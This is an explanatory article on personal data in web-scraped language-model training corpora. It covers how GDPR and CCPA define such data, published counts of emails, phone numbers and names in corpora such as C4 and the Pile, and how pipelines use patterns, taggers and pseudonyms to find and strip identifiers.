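# Personal Data in Web-Scraped Training Corpora: Removing Identifiers and Complying with the GDPR and CCPA

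## What personal data does scraped web text contain?

A web-scraped corpus is a training dataset that software builds by automatically copying web pages. Such corpora supply most of the text from which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write. Much of that text is by or about identifiable people, in sources such as staff directories, obituaries, court reports, and forum threads where someone asks about a diagnosis. Developers have little use for these personal details, but copying the pages also copies names and phone numbers, which a trained model can sometimes reproduce.

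Two groups work on the problem, and they use different words for it. Engineers write filters that find identifying details in a corpus and remove them before training. Regulators, courts and company lawyers apply privacy statutes, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), to whoever collects the text and trains on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, described scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a large-scale activity that often happens without the knowledge of the people whose data is collected.

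### How a page becomes training text

A crawler is a program that collects web text by visiting web addresses, saving their content and following links to more. Many developers don't need to run one, because Common Crawl, a US non-profit, publishes a new crawl almost every month. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes uncompressed. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole collection at more than 300 billion pages and notes that it leaves out anything behind a login, so a lot of social media is missing. The collection does include open forums, blogs and club websites.

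A saved page is mostly code, so the next step is to extract the readable text. Common Crawl publishes its own extracted plain text alongside the full captures. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's captures came to 82.68 tebibytes compressed and the plain text to 5.69. Extraction removes images and layout, but a username above a post or an email address in the signature below it is ordinary text and can remain.

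Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), is a clear example of how much cleaning follows scraping, because the Allen Institute for AI published how much data it removed step by step. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) starts with 25 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. A language filter removed pages that did not appear to be in English, 61.7% of the data by size. This filter and the removal of menus, headers and other paragraphs repeated across pages reduced the text from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes. Deduplication then removed 53.2% of documents because another copy had the same web address, and 14.9% of the remaining documents because they were empty or exactly matched another document. Rules for prose quality removed badly formatted text and fragments, and classifiers removed hateful and sexual sentences.

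The Dolma pipeline also filtered for personal details, using regular expressions (text patterns that match strings by their format) to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). If a web document had five or fewer matches, the filter replaced each one with a placeholder. If it had more, the filter removed the whole document. The filter did not cover names, jobs, towns or illnesses.

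Few model developers do all of this from scratch. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, publishes FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) further filtered FineWeb and its multilingual sequel to train an open Swiss model. They removed material from sites that had since blocked popular AI crawlers, which cut the English part from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens.

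By the time training begins, many parties have handled the text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the image-and-caption dataset CommonPool, lists them. The first are the data subject (the person the data is about), the uploader and the site host. The archiver, curators, annotators and distributor then handle the dataset. After its release, developers train models on it and people use those models. The uploader may not be the data subject, who may not know about the upload. The data subject usually deals only with the site host. If she deletes a post, the host's copy disappears, but the post remains in earlier Common Crawl snapshots and in the corpora others made from them.

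### PII, personal data and personal information

Personally identifiable information (PII) is a US administrative term that engineers adopted. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) quotes a US government definition that covers information that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", such as names, social security numbers and biometric records. In a data pipeline, PII means only what the filter looks for, which for Dolma was three kinds of string.

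The GDPR defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes opinions, habits and working hours as well as identifiers. The information need not be sensitive, and it remains personal data after it is published. A person can be identifiable even if the text never names them, provided that somebody could reasonably work out who they are.

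The CCPA covers "personal information", which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is "Personal Information"?* explains as data that identifies, or can be associated with, a person or household. Including households is a Californian addition. The statute excludes "publicly available information", which can include much of what people post openly. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) point out in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* that Japan, by contrast, protects personal information even after it has appeared in a newspaper or online.

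The three terms differ because they have different purposes. A filter has to process terabytes of text with little compute, so its makers define PII by what a pattern can match. The GDPR protects people against uses of information about them, so information about a person remains personal data wherever it goes. The CCPA governs what businesses do with consumers' information, and its definition excludes some information that is already public. A developer can therefore truthfully say they have removed all PII from a corpus that still contains a lot of personal data. Conversely, an email filter will mask a company's general enquiries address, which need not be personal data.

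The GDPR is an EU regulation that has applied since May 2018. It covers controllers, which are the companies, charities, public bodies and other organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle data on their behalf. An organisation outside the EU is also covered if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The CCPA, a California statute, took effect in January 2020. Voters expanded it later that year, and the main revisions date from January 2023, according to the law firm Cooley's annotated text. It protects California residents and applies to for-profit businesses that operate in the state and meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, dealings in the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or at least half their revenue from selling or sharing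 such information. A non-profit like Common Crawl therefore generally falls outside the CCPA, but the GDPR has no general exception for non-profits. A large AI company with customers in the EU and California has to comply with both laws.

### One forum post

The categories are easier to follow on a single case. Suppose that a user called fellrunner_marta84 writes this on an open running forum (she, the village and everyone in it are invented):

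> Hello from Marta, the midwife in Velm (population 900). I'm running again after my multiple sclerosis diagnosis. If you want company on the hills, write to marta84@example.org. Jonas coaches the juniors on Tuesdays.

Privacy researchers separate direct identifiers, which identify one person by themselves, from quasi-identifiers, which do so only in combination. The Norwegian welfare agency NAV uses this split in its guide *Identifying personal information in text* and gives age, gender, town, employer and ethnicity as examples of quasi-identifiers. Article 9 of the GDPR also prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as data about health, religion, ethnicity and sexuality, unless an exception applies.

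| Detail | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| marta84@example.org | Direct identifier | One mailbox, one owner |
| fellrunner_marta84 | Direct identifier | Unique on the forum, and searchable elsewhere if she uses it on other sites |
| Marta, midwife, Velm, runner, perhaps born in 1984 | Quasi-identifiers | Each fits many people, but together they probably fit one |
| Multiple sclerosis diagnosis | Special-category data | Health |
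| Jonas, junior coach, Tuesdays | Data about a third person | He is identifiable locally and did not write the post |

A village of 900 probably has only one midwife, so "the midwife in Velm" identifies someone to people nearby as well as a full name would. Jonas can be identified too, although he wrote nothing. The post gives his first name, his role and the day he can be found, and Marta's introduction suggests where. Under the GDPR, the whole post is personal data, partly Marta's and partly his. A filter like Dolma's would mask only the email address.

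Better software does not simply close this gap, as an example from NAV's guide shows: "Ole works as a carpenter and goes to church every Sunday." The usual tool for finding people in text is named-entity recognition (NER), a trained model that labels the names of people, places and organisations. It can find Ole's name, but his trade and churchgoing are quasi-identifiers, not names. His churchgoing also suggests his religion.

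The risk a personal detail poses depends heavily on what appears with it. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions from several countries and classifies personal information by type and by risk. The types are characteristics from birth (nationality, caste), statuses that develop during a life (immunisation), membership of social groups (a softball team), character strings (phone and card numbers), records (health files) and situations (a date, a GPS position). Information is low-risk if it fits a large group, medium-risk if it fits a small group and reveals nothing sensitive, and high-risk if it singles out one person or exposes something sensitive about a small group. The risk is extreme if the text both singles someone out and reveals something sensitive about them, as Marta's post does by giving her email address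 one sentence away from her diagnosis.

### What researchers have counted

Subramani and colleagues then searched two corpora that many models of the time had been trained on. C4 is a cleaned English extract of the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, with 365 million documents. The Pile combines 22 smaller collections, including research papers, patents, subtitles and web text. The team ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with trained models, alongside their own regular expressions. Presidio flagged 1.44 billion names, 19.6 million phone numbers, 9.1 million email addresses and 1.9 million IP addresses in C4, and 3.27 billion names in the Pile.

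Those counts are raw hits, and a hand check of 200 per type in C4 found that many were false for some types. Precision, the share of hits that are correct, was 99% for Presidio's email addresses and 95.5% for its phone numbers, but 52% for names and 26% for IP addresses. Presidio also reported 2.35 million US social security numbers, but every one in the checked sample was false. Halving the name total to allow for false hits still leaves some 750 million mentions in C4, though the number of people named is lower because one page may name the same person many times.

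The team also read the 100 C4 documents with the most hits, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were dumps of mobile phone numbers with their owners' full names, eight were US voter lists with home addresses, and five were logs of bank transactions. Forty-three turned out to be lists of book numbers, product codes and the like. About 98% of the documents with any hit had six or fewer, so most of the personal information in C4 is scattered across ordinary pages. Nearly 2.5% of all hits had a different type of personal information within 200 characters, often a name beside a contact detail, as in Marta's post.

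In the same year, Elazar and colleagues applied one set of regular expressions to ten corpora, checked 100 random matches per type of personal data in each, and scaled the totals by the share that were correct. Their estimates for C4 are close to Presidio's counts after correction for precision, and because the detectors were different, this agreement is a fair reason to trust both. The worst corpus they examined was mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual crawl, with an estimated 4 billion phone numbers, or roughly one per document.

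The estimates disagree for the Pile, however. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) counted about 278,000 phone numbers in the common US format, while Elazar and colleagues had estimated 38 million. The newer count used stricter rules, which reject invalid area codes, placeholder numbers and digits near a mention of an ISBN or part number. Subramani and colleagues also hand-checked the older detector's phone hits in the Pile and found that almost none were real, whereas Elazar and colleagues had put the precision at 65%.

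The two checks cannot both be right about the corpus as a whole. Sampling may explain part of the gap, because the 2026 team drew hits from each of five kinds of source, including academic text, where long numbers are common. One of their examples is 2147483647, the largest integer many programs can store, which begins with 214, an area code for Dallas. The lower figure looks more credible for a corpus with so much technical material, though it covers only US and Canadian phone numbers. The estimates for email and IP addresses differed much less between the two checks.

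| Corpus | Estimate by | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Subramani and colleagues (2023, Presidio hits times precision) | 9.0 million | 18.7 million | 0.5 million |
| C4 | Elazar and colleagues | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 0.8 million |
| The Pile | Elazar and colleagues | 19.8 million | 38 million | 4 million |
| The Pile | Subramani and colleagues (2026) | 12.6 million | 0.3 million | 4.4 million |
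| RedPajama | Elazar and colleagues | 35.2 million | 70.2 million | 1.1 million |
| OSCAR | Elazar and colleagues | 62.8 million | 107 million | 3.2 million |
| mC4-en | Elazar and colleagues | 201 million | 4 billion | 97.8 million |

All of these figures estimate the detectors' correct hits. Finding what the detectors missed would require annotating whole documents by hand, so the figures are best read as minimums for the types of personal data the detectors cover.

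C4 and the Pile date from 2019 and 2020, and counts for newer corpora are scarce, partly because commercial developers rarely describe their data. Dolma offers an indirect count. Its filter masked personal data in 0.02% of documents and deleted another 0.001%, or about one document in 5,000 overall. Estimates for C4 imply at least one email address per 48 documents. Even if several addresses often share a page, the two rates differ by something like a hundredfold. The gap more likely comes from how the filter ran or how its makers counted than from a cleaner web, so 0.02% is a poor guide to how common PII is.

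*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports phone numbers in 5.6% of roughly 94,000 rows, a rate nearer to C4's. The dataset pairs scraped pages with the prompts and outputs of models that extract information from them, and the count used OpenAI's privacy-filter model, a trained detector. Users of a scraping tool chose the pages, so they are not a random sample of the web, and some of the numbers belong to businesses. For instance, 48 rows refer to one studio that had put its booking line and its trainers' names on its own website. Scraped pages can also contain secrets that nobody meant to publish. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a security firm's finding of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive.

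Marta's post is risky because it links a person to a sensitive fact. Minamoto and colleagues counted such texts in Japanese, which none of the studies above did. They sampled 2.61 million texts from a corpus built on Common Crawl and looked for what Japanese law calls special care-required personal information, which includes an identifiable person's medical history, disability, criminal record, race or creed. An NER model found personal names in 1.06 million of the texts, about 41%. Two small language models then classified those texts, and both flagged 2,373 as candidates. A larger model, with some manual correction, confirmed 1,216 of them, of which 377 concerned medical history, 316 disability and 261 crime.

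That is one text in about 2,100, and the true rate is probably higher, because two small models had to agree before a text went forward. One of them flagged 72,262 texts. In a hand check of 100 of those, 11 were correct, which suggests about 8,000 genuine cases, or one text in 330. At these two rates, the full corpus of 184 million texts would contain roughly 86,000 to 560,000 in which a named person appears with an illness, a disability, a criminal case or a similar fact. Even the higher figure leaves out people the text does not name, because the search began with names. If the midwife in Velm had left "Marta" out of the post about her diagnosis, the search would have missed it, though her neighbours would still have known who wrote it.

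## How do developers find and strip names, usernames and locations?

Developers apply their methods roughly in order of how much compute they need. They first exclude whole sites and pages, then search what remains for text patterns. A few teams also use a trained tagger or have a language model read the text, but the developers of most billion-page corpora with published recipes stop after the patterns. Patterns work well for email and IP addresses, but names, usernames and locations have no fixed format, so they usually stay in the training text.

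### Excluding sites and pages

Leaving a page out is the easiest way to protect the people on it. Common Crawl's archive already lacks pages behind a login, and developers who run their own crawler can set further limits. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a later family of open models from the Allen Institute, describes a crawler for academic PDFs that identified itself to sites and did not bypass paywalls. It also obeyed robots.txt, the file in which site owners list what crawlers should not visit.

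For ordinary web pages, the Olmo team started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and dropped every page whose URL contained a blocklisted word. This removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion pages, or 0.9%. The blocklists target spam and adult sites, so they don't filter out patients' forums.

Soldaini and colleagues had stricter rules for the Reddit part of Dolma. They left out 26,123 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content, and they discarded posts that the author had deleted or a moderator had removed. Skipping deleted posts respects the author's choice, but it misses posts deleted after the archive copied them. They also dropped comments under 500 characters and opening posts under 400. Marta's post has 215 characters, so on Reddit it would have been dropped for its length. On a small running forum, it shares a page with the rest of its thread,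 so a length rule would probably keep it.

### Regular expressions

*mOSCAR* (2024), on a multilingual corpus of text and images, prints its regular expressions in full, and the one for email addresses is short enough to read symbol by symbol:

```
^[\w\.]+@[\w-]+\.[\w-]{2,4}$
```

The email pattern accepts one or more letters, digits, underscores or dots before the @. After the @, it requires a domain name, which may contain hyphens, then a dot and an ending of two to four characters such as "org". It matches marta84@example.org but misses addresses that have a hyphen or a plus sign before the @ or that end in ".museum".

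The signs ^ and $ tie the match to the start and end of the string, so the pattern misses an address in the middle of a sentence unless the software first splits the text into words. Even then it would miss Marta's address, which ends her sentence, unless the software also stripped the full stop attached to it. The longer email pattern in *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on a model for writing code, avoids this by allowing spaces, commas, brackets and full stops on either side of the address.

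Small omissions like these matter when a pattern runs over billions of pages. FineWeb's email pattern originally omitted capital letters. On the dataset's discussion page, kimcando (2024) pointed to an address in capitals that the filter had missed (*is this published dataset finished PII process too?*). A FineWeb maintainer agreed that the pattern was at fault and promised a fix.

Validity checks filter out strings that look like an identifier but are something else. Some checks are built into the pattern. SantaCoder's pattern for IP addresses limits each of the four numbers to 255, though a software version such as 2.4.1.0 still matches. Other checks run after matching, as when Elazar and colleagues discarded email matches with no dot in the domain and numeric matches near "ISBN" or "DOI".

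Card numbers allow a much better check, because the last digit depends on all the others. HexDocs' *Text.PII*, the documentation of a small redaction library, pairs its card pattern with this test, the Luhn checksum. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the right-hand end, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled or not. A genuine card number gives a multiple of 10.

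Developers use the number 5500 0000 0000 0004 to test payment systems. The first 5 falls on a doubled position, so it becomes 10 and then 1. The other 5 and the final 4 stay as they are, and the zeros add nothing. The total is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, so the number passes. If it ended in 5, the total would be 11 and the number would fail. Only one of the ten possible final digits passes for any given set of preceding digits, so the test rejects about 90% of random digit strings that look like cards. mOSCAR's card pattern checks only the length and the opening digits.

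Phone numbers are hard to detect reliably because they have no check digit and look like part numbers, book numbers and prices. *GlotCC* (2024) reports that its minority-language corpus, built with FineWeb's code, keeps them because of the high rate of false positives. FineWeb also keeps them, since its filter covers only email addresses and public IP addresses, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Phone numbers can therefore reach models trained on these corpora. *EngGPT2* (2026), on a model developed using the multilingual FineWeb-2, warns that names and phone numbers may still be present and mentions a form for requesting removal.

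Some developers use patterns for more kinds of data. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web corpus, lists patterns for passport, identity-card and bank account numbers, GPS positions and physical addresses, besides the usual three types. Patterns can go little further with locations. A GPS position is a pair of numbers, and a street address often contains a house number and a word like "Road", but a place name like "Velm" has no distinctive format. Loose patterns can also wrongly match ordinary words. mOSCAR's passport pattern accepts any run of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits, so it would match the word "MIDWIFE" in capitals.

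### Named-entity recognition

To find names, software has to use the words around them, as a named-entity recognition (NER) model does. According to NAV's guide, capital letters help with this in English and Norwegian. The guide also describes a simpler aid called a gazetteer, a list of known names. Software stores the list as a tree in which names with the same beginning share a branch, so it can search for thousands of names quickly. A gazetteer of villages would find Velm if it were on the list. If the gazetteer listed cities, it would also flag the ordinary words "Reading" and "Nice" at the start of a sentence.

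Presidio, the Microsoft tool used for some of the C4 counts, has built-in detectors, and users can add their own or run only the ones they want. It supports English by default, but Norwegian requires extra setup.

A dataset filtered with Presidio may still contain names, because users choose which detectors to run. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), on a dataset of posts and comments from the site Moltbook, describes running Presidio over 2.66 million text fields without a detector for names. The detectors covered email addresses, phone numbers, cards, bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and US social security and tax numbers, plus three added patterns for passwords, access keys and wallet recovery phrases. The run masked 13,373 items, more than half of them wallet addresses. *The German Commons* (2025), on 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, also combines Presidio with patterns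 for six types of formatted data and does not remove names.

BigCode, the project behind the StarCoder family of open models for writing code, set out to remove names. It first tried pattern matching and commercial software. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports that neither met the project's requirements on source code, so BigCode paid 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to mark personal details by hand and trained its own tagger on the result. The tagger labels names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and keys.

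NVIDIA offers something similar ready-made in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data. Its documentation page *PII Identification and Removal* lists twelve types of personal data, including people's names, street addresses, other locations and dates, but not usernames.

### Language models as taggers

A language model can also do the tagging. OpenAI released one for this purpose, the Privacy Filter, in April 2026, with weights that anyone can download. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), engineers first trained a small model to generate text, then replaced its output layer, which predicted the next token, with one that labels each token in the input. They also let the model use the text on both sides of a token, up to 128 tokens each way, whereas a text generator uses only the text before it.

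The eight labels cover private people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, URLs and dates, plus account numbers and secrets (passwords and keys). For each token, the model gives a probability for each of 33 classes. Each label has four classes, because a token can begin, continue or end a detail, or be the whole of it, and the remaining class means "nothing private". Viterbi decoding then finds the most probable valid sequence of classes, which rules out, for example, the end of a name that never began. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

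The model processes the whole input in one pass and writes no answer, so it takes much less computation than a chatbot of the same size. Only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters are active, because each token passes through only a few of the model's specialised parts.

The main advance over older tools is that the labels are limited to "private" information. A pattern can't tell a personal phone number from a company's booking line, but this model was trained to use context and to keep public information. The label for people also covers usernames and handles that identify a specific person. The labels are fixed, so a developer who wants different ones has to train the model further. GLiNER models, another type of tagger, let developers choose the labels at run time. In principle a developer could ask such a model for occupations or illnesses, which no tool above has a label for. *RedactionBench*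 (2026) gives the size of NVIDIA's version as 445 million parameters.

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model to find identifiers. NeMo Curator has this option, and its default prompt describes the model as an "expert redactor" and instructs it to list every identifying detail exactly as written. The software searches the text for those exact strings, so if the model corrected the spelling of a name, the original would stay.

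For its academic PDFs, the Olmo team used language models to judge whole documents instead of marking words. It ran the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, on the first page of each PDF to check for details that are sensitive by themselves, such as government IDs and logins, and for medical, employment, location or similar facts tied to a specific person. It then used the 4-billion-parameter version to classify the type of document from the first 5,000 characters. The type matters because a bank statement may contain the same names and employers as a conference paper, but only the bank statement should be removed. The team's rule was to ask "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs and left 148 million.

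### Cost per page

Filtering with rules takes very little computing time or money. Soldaini and colleagues measured 122 processor-hours per terabyte when they reproduced C4's filtering recipe with their toolkit. At Dolma's average of about 2,600 bytes per web page, that is roughly a thousandth of a second per page for all the rules, and the patterns for personal details would be a small part of that. The Olmo team spent about $11,300 on rule-based cleaning of 252.6 billion pages, or between four and five cents per million pages.

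Published timings for trained taggers are scarcer. A sample output in OpenAI's model card shows 65.1 milliseconds for a 30-character sentence. That is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single run on unstated hardware and a real pipeline would process many pages at once. At 65 milliseconds a page, tagging the 9.7 billion web pages left after the Olmo team's deduplication would take one machine 20 years, or a thousand machines one week. At an assumed two dollars per machine-hour, that would cost about $350,000, roughly thirty times what the team spent on all its rules.

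A large company could pay that, but builders of open corpora try to avoid much smaller costs. To save money, the Olmo team trained a far simpler classifier to sort its pages by topic instead of using an existing one with 140 million parameters. Many NER models are about as large as the 140-million-parameter model, and NVIDIA's GLiNER tagger is three times larger. Soldaini and colleagues likewise called Presidio "impractical" at Dolma's size and used patterns instead, accepting some loss of accuracy for speed.

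Developers use more compute-intensive tools on smaller amounts of text. The German corpus processed with Presidio has about 1% of the tokens in FineWeb. The Olmo team's smaller Gemma model processed at most 0.8 trillion characters of PDFs, while the web pool contained 36.5 trillion bytes, more than 45 times as much. A pipeline can also use a small model to select text for a larger one. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, describes using this method to find names in web addresses. The pipeline replaced the slashes and hyphens in each address with spaces, and a small NER model looked for a person's name in the resulting words. If it found one, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters checked whether the name belonged to a public figure. The pipeline removed the page if the name did not.

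### What replaces a hit

Deleting the whole document is the crudest and safest response. Dolma's filter did this only to pages with many matches for personal data. Such pages are often lists, like the dumps of phone numbers and voter records in C4, and masking the numbers would still leave their owners' names. The filter deleted Reddit posts with even one match, because the posts are short.

In other pages, Dolma's filter replaced personal details with placeholders naming their type. NeMo Curator can insert similar placeholders, but by default it only deletes the detail, so a sentence can end at "and my email is".

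FineWeb's filter instead inserts a dummy email address, such as email@example.com. GlotCC's filter does the same, and replaces IP addresses with one of six that did not respond when its makers tested them. SantaCoder's pipeline put five random characters before "@example.com". Dummies keep sentences natural, but they make a corpus harder to audit. The FineWeb user who found the address in capitals also reported a second address as missed, but it was a dummy that the filter had inserted.

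*Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, replaces whatever Presidio finds with fictitious but realistic values. It argues that placeholders change the format of personal details so much that a model might later handle real ones badly. Soldaini and colleagues compared deletion with placeholders by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data, and the two did equally well. But their filter touched only about one page in 5,000, so the test doesn't show what happens when a filter replaces every name in a corpus. One worry about realistic substitutes is that if the filter misses a real phone number, nobody can tell it from the invented ones around it.

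Developers can also have a language model rewrite the text and train on the new version. To improve scores on question answering, the Olmo team had GPT-4o mini turn posts and replies from academic subreddits into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the data for a late stage of training. Rewriting a post would normally also remove its author's username and turns of phrase, but a model given no instruction about names may well keep one.

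### Usernames

People make up their own usernames, so no pattern describes them, and NER models seldom recognize them as names. A username can also appear in many places. In Marta's thread, "fellrunner_marta84" appears above her post. Replies may address her as "@fellrunner_marta84" or quote her under "fellrunner_marta84 wrote", and the link to her profile probably ends with her username. A filter that removes only the line above the post leaves the other copies.

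*StarCoder* (2023) reports that BigCode's tagger achieved F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of more than 90% for names, email addresses and IP addresses, but 59.39% for usernames. The paper attributes the low username score to crowd-workers also marking usernames inside social media links. Extra synthetic training data improved results for every type except usernames, and the team left usernames out of the redaction.

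Its successor works around the problem for sites that record who wrote each message, such as the code-sharing site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the software numbers the participants in each conversation, so the second becomes username_1. It puts this pseudonym at the start of each of their comments and removes mentions of the real username from the messages. It is still clear who is answering whom, but the numbers are assigned separately in each conversation, so the pseudonyms do not link a person's comments in one conversation to those in another.

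This method misses mentions of people who did not take part in the conversation, so if others discuss Marta in a thread where she never posted, her username stays. It also works only if the participants are known in advance. Once a crawler's output has become plain text, nothing marks "fellrunner_marta84" as a username, and the software would first have to work out how each forum lays out its pages. *The German Commons* describes a blunter, partial remedy, which is to replace every web address along with any username in it.

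Hashing is a common alternative, and NeMo Curator offers it with three standard functions. A hash function turns any string into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly reverse, but it always turns the same string into the same code. Suppose fellrunner_marta84 uses that username on the running forum, a parents' forum and a support group for people with multiple sclerosis. If a developer hashes the usernames in a whole corpus, hers becomes, say, 7c1e0b in all three places, so her posts remain linked. If one post reveals who she is, perhaps by mentioning the midwife's practice in Velm, it also identifies her as the author of all the others.

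Anyone who already knows her username can also run it through the same hash function and search for the result. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but her posts remain linked to each other. Only a different key for each thread would break the links between threads, which amounts to StarCoder 2's numbering. Under the GDPR, hashing a username is pseudonymisation, not anonymisation, so the posts are still personal data.

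### Marta's post after each stage

Suppose that every detector finds everything its labels cover, which no real one does. The post would then fare like this:

| Stage | What it replaces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Site exclusion | Nothing, since the forum is open and on no blocklist | The whole page |
| Regular expressions | The email address | Username, names, village, job, diagnosis |
| NER for people and places | Marta, Jonas, Velm | Username, job, population, diagnosis, Tuesdays |
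| OpenAI's eight labels | The username as well | Job, population, diagnosis, Tuesdays |

With placeholders in capitals, the text at the end of the last stage reads:

> Hello from PERSON, the midwife in ADDRESS (population 900). I'm running again after my multiple sclerosis diagnosis. If you want company on the hills, write to EMAIL. PERSON coaches the juniors on Tuesdays.

The diagnosis is the most sensitive thing Marta wrote, and it remains after every stage because none of these tools has a label for it. Adding a health label would not clearly be better, because a filter that removed every mention of an illness would also remove most of what a model could learn about medicine. The sentence is sensitive because it is connected to Marta, and her job and the size of the village can still reveal that connection.

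The Olmo team's test for PDFs is the only one here that checks whether personal details are connected to a specific person. Gemma would probably flag the post, since it links a medical fact and a job to one person. The next step under the rules is to decide whether this type of document is meant for the public, which an open forum thread arguably is. A strict reading would remove the post, while a lenient one would keep all of it, including the email address.

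### What corpora with published recipes do

| Corpus | Details it covers | Method | On a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (web pages) | Email, phone, IP | Regular expressions | Placeholder; six or more hits delete the page |
| FineWeb, GlotCC | Email, public IP | Regular expressions | Dummy address |
| WanJuan-CC | Email, phone, IP, passport, identity card, bank account, GPS, physical address | Regular expressions | Generic placeholder |
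| The German Commons | Email, phone, IP, card, bank account, URL | Regular expressions and Presidio | Generic replacement |
| StarCoder 2 (code and discussions) | Names, usernames, email, IP, keys, passwords | Trained tagger | Redaction; numbered pseudonyms for participants |
| Olmo 3 (PDFs) | Sensitive details tied to a person | Language models | Document deleted |
| Olmo 3 (web pages) | None listed | None listed | None listed |

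The bottom row is surprising because Dolma had a step for personal details in 2024, but *Olmo 3* lists no such step for the web pages in Dolma's successor. It describes that pipeline step by step, with the share of pages that each rule removed. The team may have dropped the filter or left it out of the description. Either way, the careful screening applies only to the PDFs, and web pages make up most of the corpus.

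*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text whose filters vary by source. The filter for personal details runs on academic papers, US court decisions and Common Crawl pages under open licences, but not on the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital collection of works on natural history. Skipping that collection seems a sensible way to save effort.

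The table also shows that removing names and usernames depends heavily on a site's structure. StarCoder 2 is the only corpus listed whose filter covers both, and most of its text comes from sites where software can identify who wrote what. For its other sources, the filtering was narrower. The tagger removed only names, keys and email addresses from software documentation and mathematical web pages, and pattern matching removed only email addresses from academic papers.

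The companies with the most capable models publish far less about their filters. OpenAI lists preparing training corpora as an intended use of its Privacy Filter, and says in its release announcement that it runs a fine-tuned version in its own "privacy-preserving workflows". It does not name those workflows, so it is unclear whether its models' training text goes through the filter.

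## How much do the filters miss, and what do they remove by mistake?

Real detectors miss some personal details and flag some ordinary text as personal. The example of Marta's post left this out by assuming that detectors find everything their labels cover. In a web-scraped corpus, even low error rates add up to millions of mistakes.

### Small error rates and a billion documents

A true positive (TP) is a real personal detail that the detector flags, a false positive (FP) is something else that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is a real detail that it misses. Two ratios follow:

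- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Engineers also use the false-positive rate, which is the share of documents without the detail that the detector flags anyway. Suppose a detector with 98% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate processes a billion documents, of which 5% contain an email address and 0.01% contain a passport number.

| | Email addresses | Passport numbers |
|---|---|---|
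| Documents with one | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Found | 49 million | 98,000 |
| Missed | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Flagged by mistake | 4.75 million | 5 million |
| Precision | 91% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but its precision is far lower for passports because only about one document in 10,000 contains a passport number. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to only 9%. For half the hits to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one document in 10,000.

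How much the low precision matters depends on what happens to the hits. If the software only masks them, the corpus loses five million strings of letters and digits, a tiny loss across a billion documents. But nobody could check all 5.1 million hits by hand to find the 98,000 real ones.

The missed addresses need not be a random million either: FineWeb's original pattern missed all those written in capitals.

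### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues looked for personal details that remained in DataComp CommonPool after its makers had taken steps to protect privacy. The dataset consists of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022. It stores the captions and the web addresses of the images, so each user has to download the images. The makers ran the SCRFD face detector over the images, and the download script blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off.

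In April 2025 the team downloaded the official small version, a random 0.1% of the dataset containing 12.8 million image-caption pairs. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The team extracted text from the remaining images with character-recognition software, then ran Presidio on that text and the captions. The table shows how many samples Presidio flagged for each type of personal detail.

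| Type of detail | In captions | In text within images |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Dates and times | 500,000 | 880,000 |
| Demographic details | 86,000 | 240,000 |
| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical details | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Web addresses | 5,200 | 2,400 |
| Government ID numbers | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Business ID numbers | 3,000 | 2,300 |
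| Financial ID numbers | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| IP addresses | 494 | 22 |
| Vehicle ID numbers | 171 | 133 |

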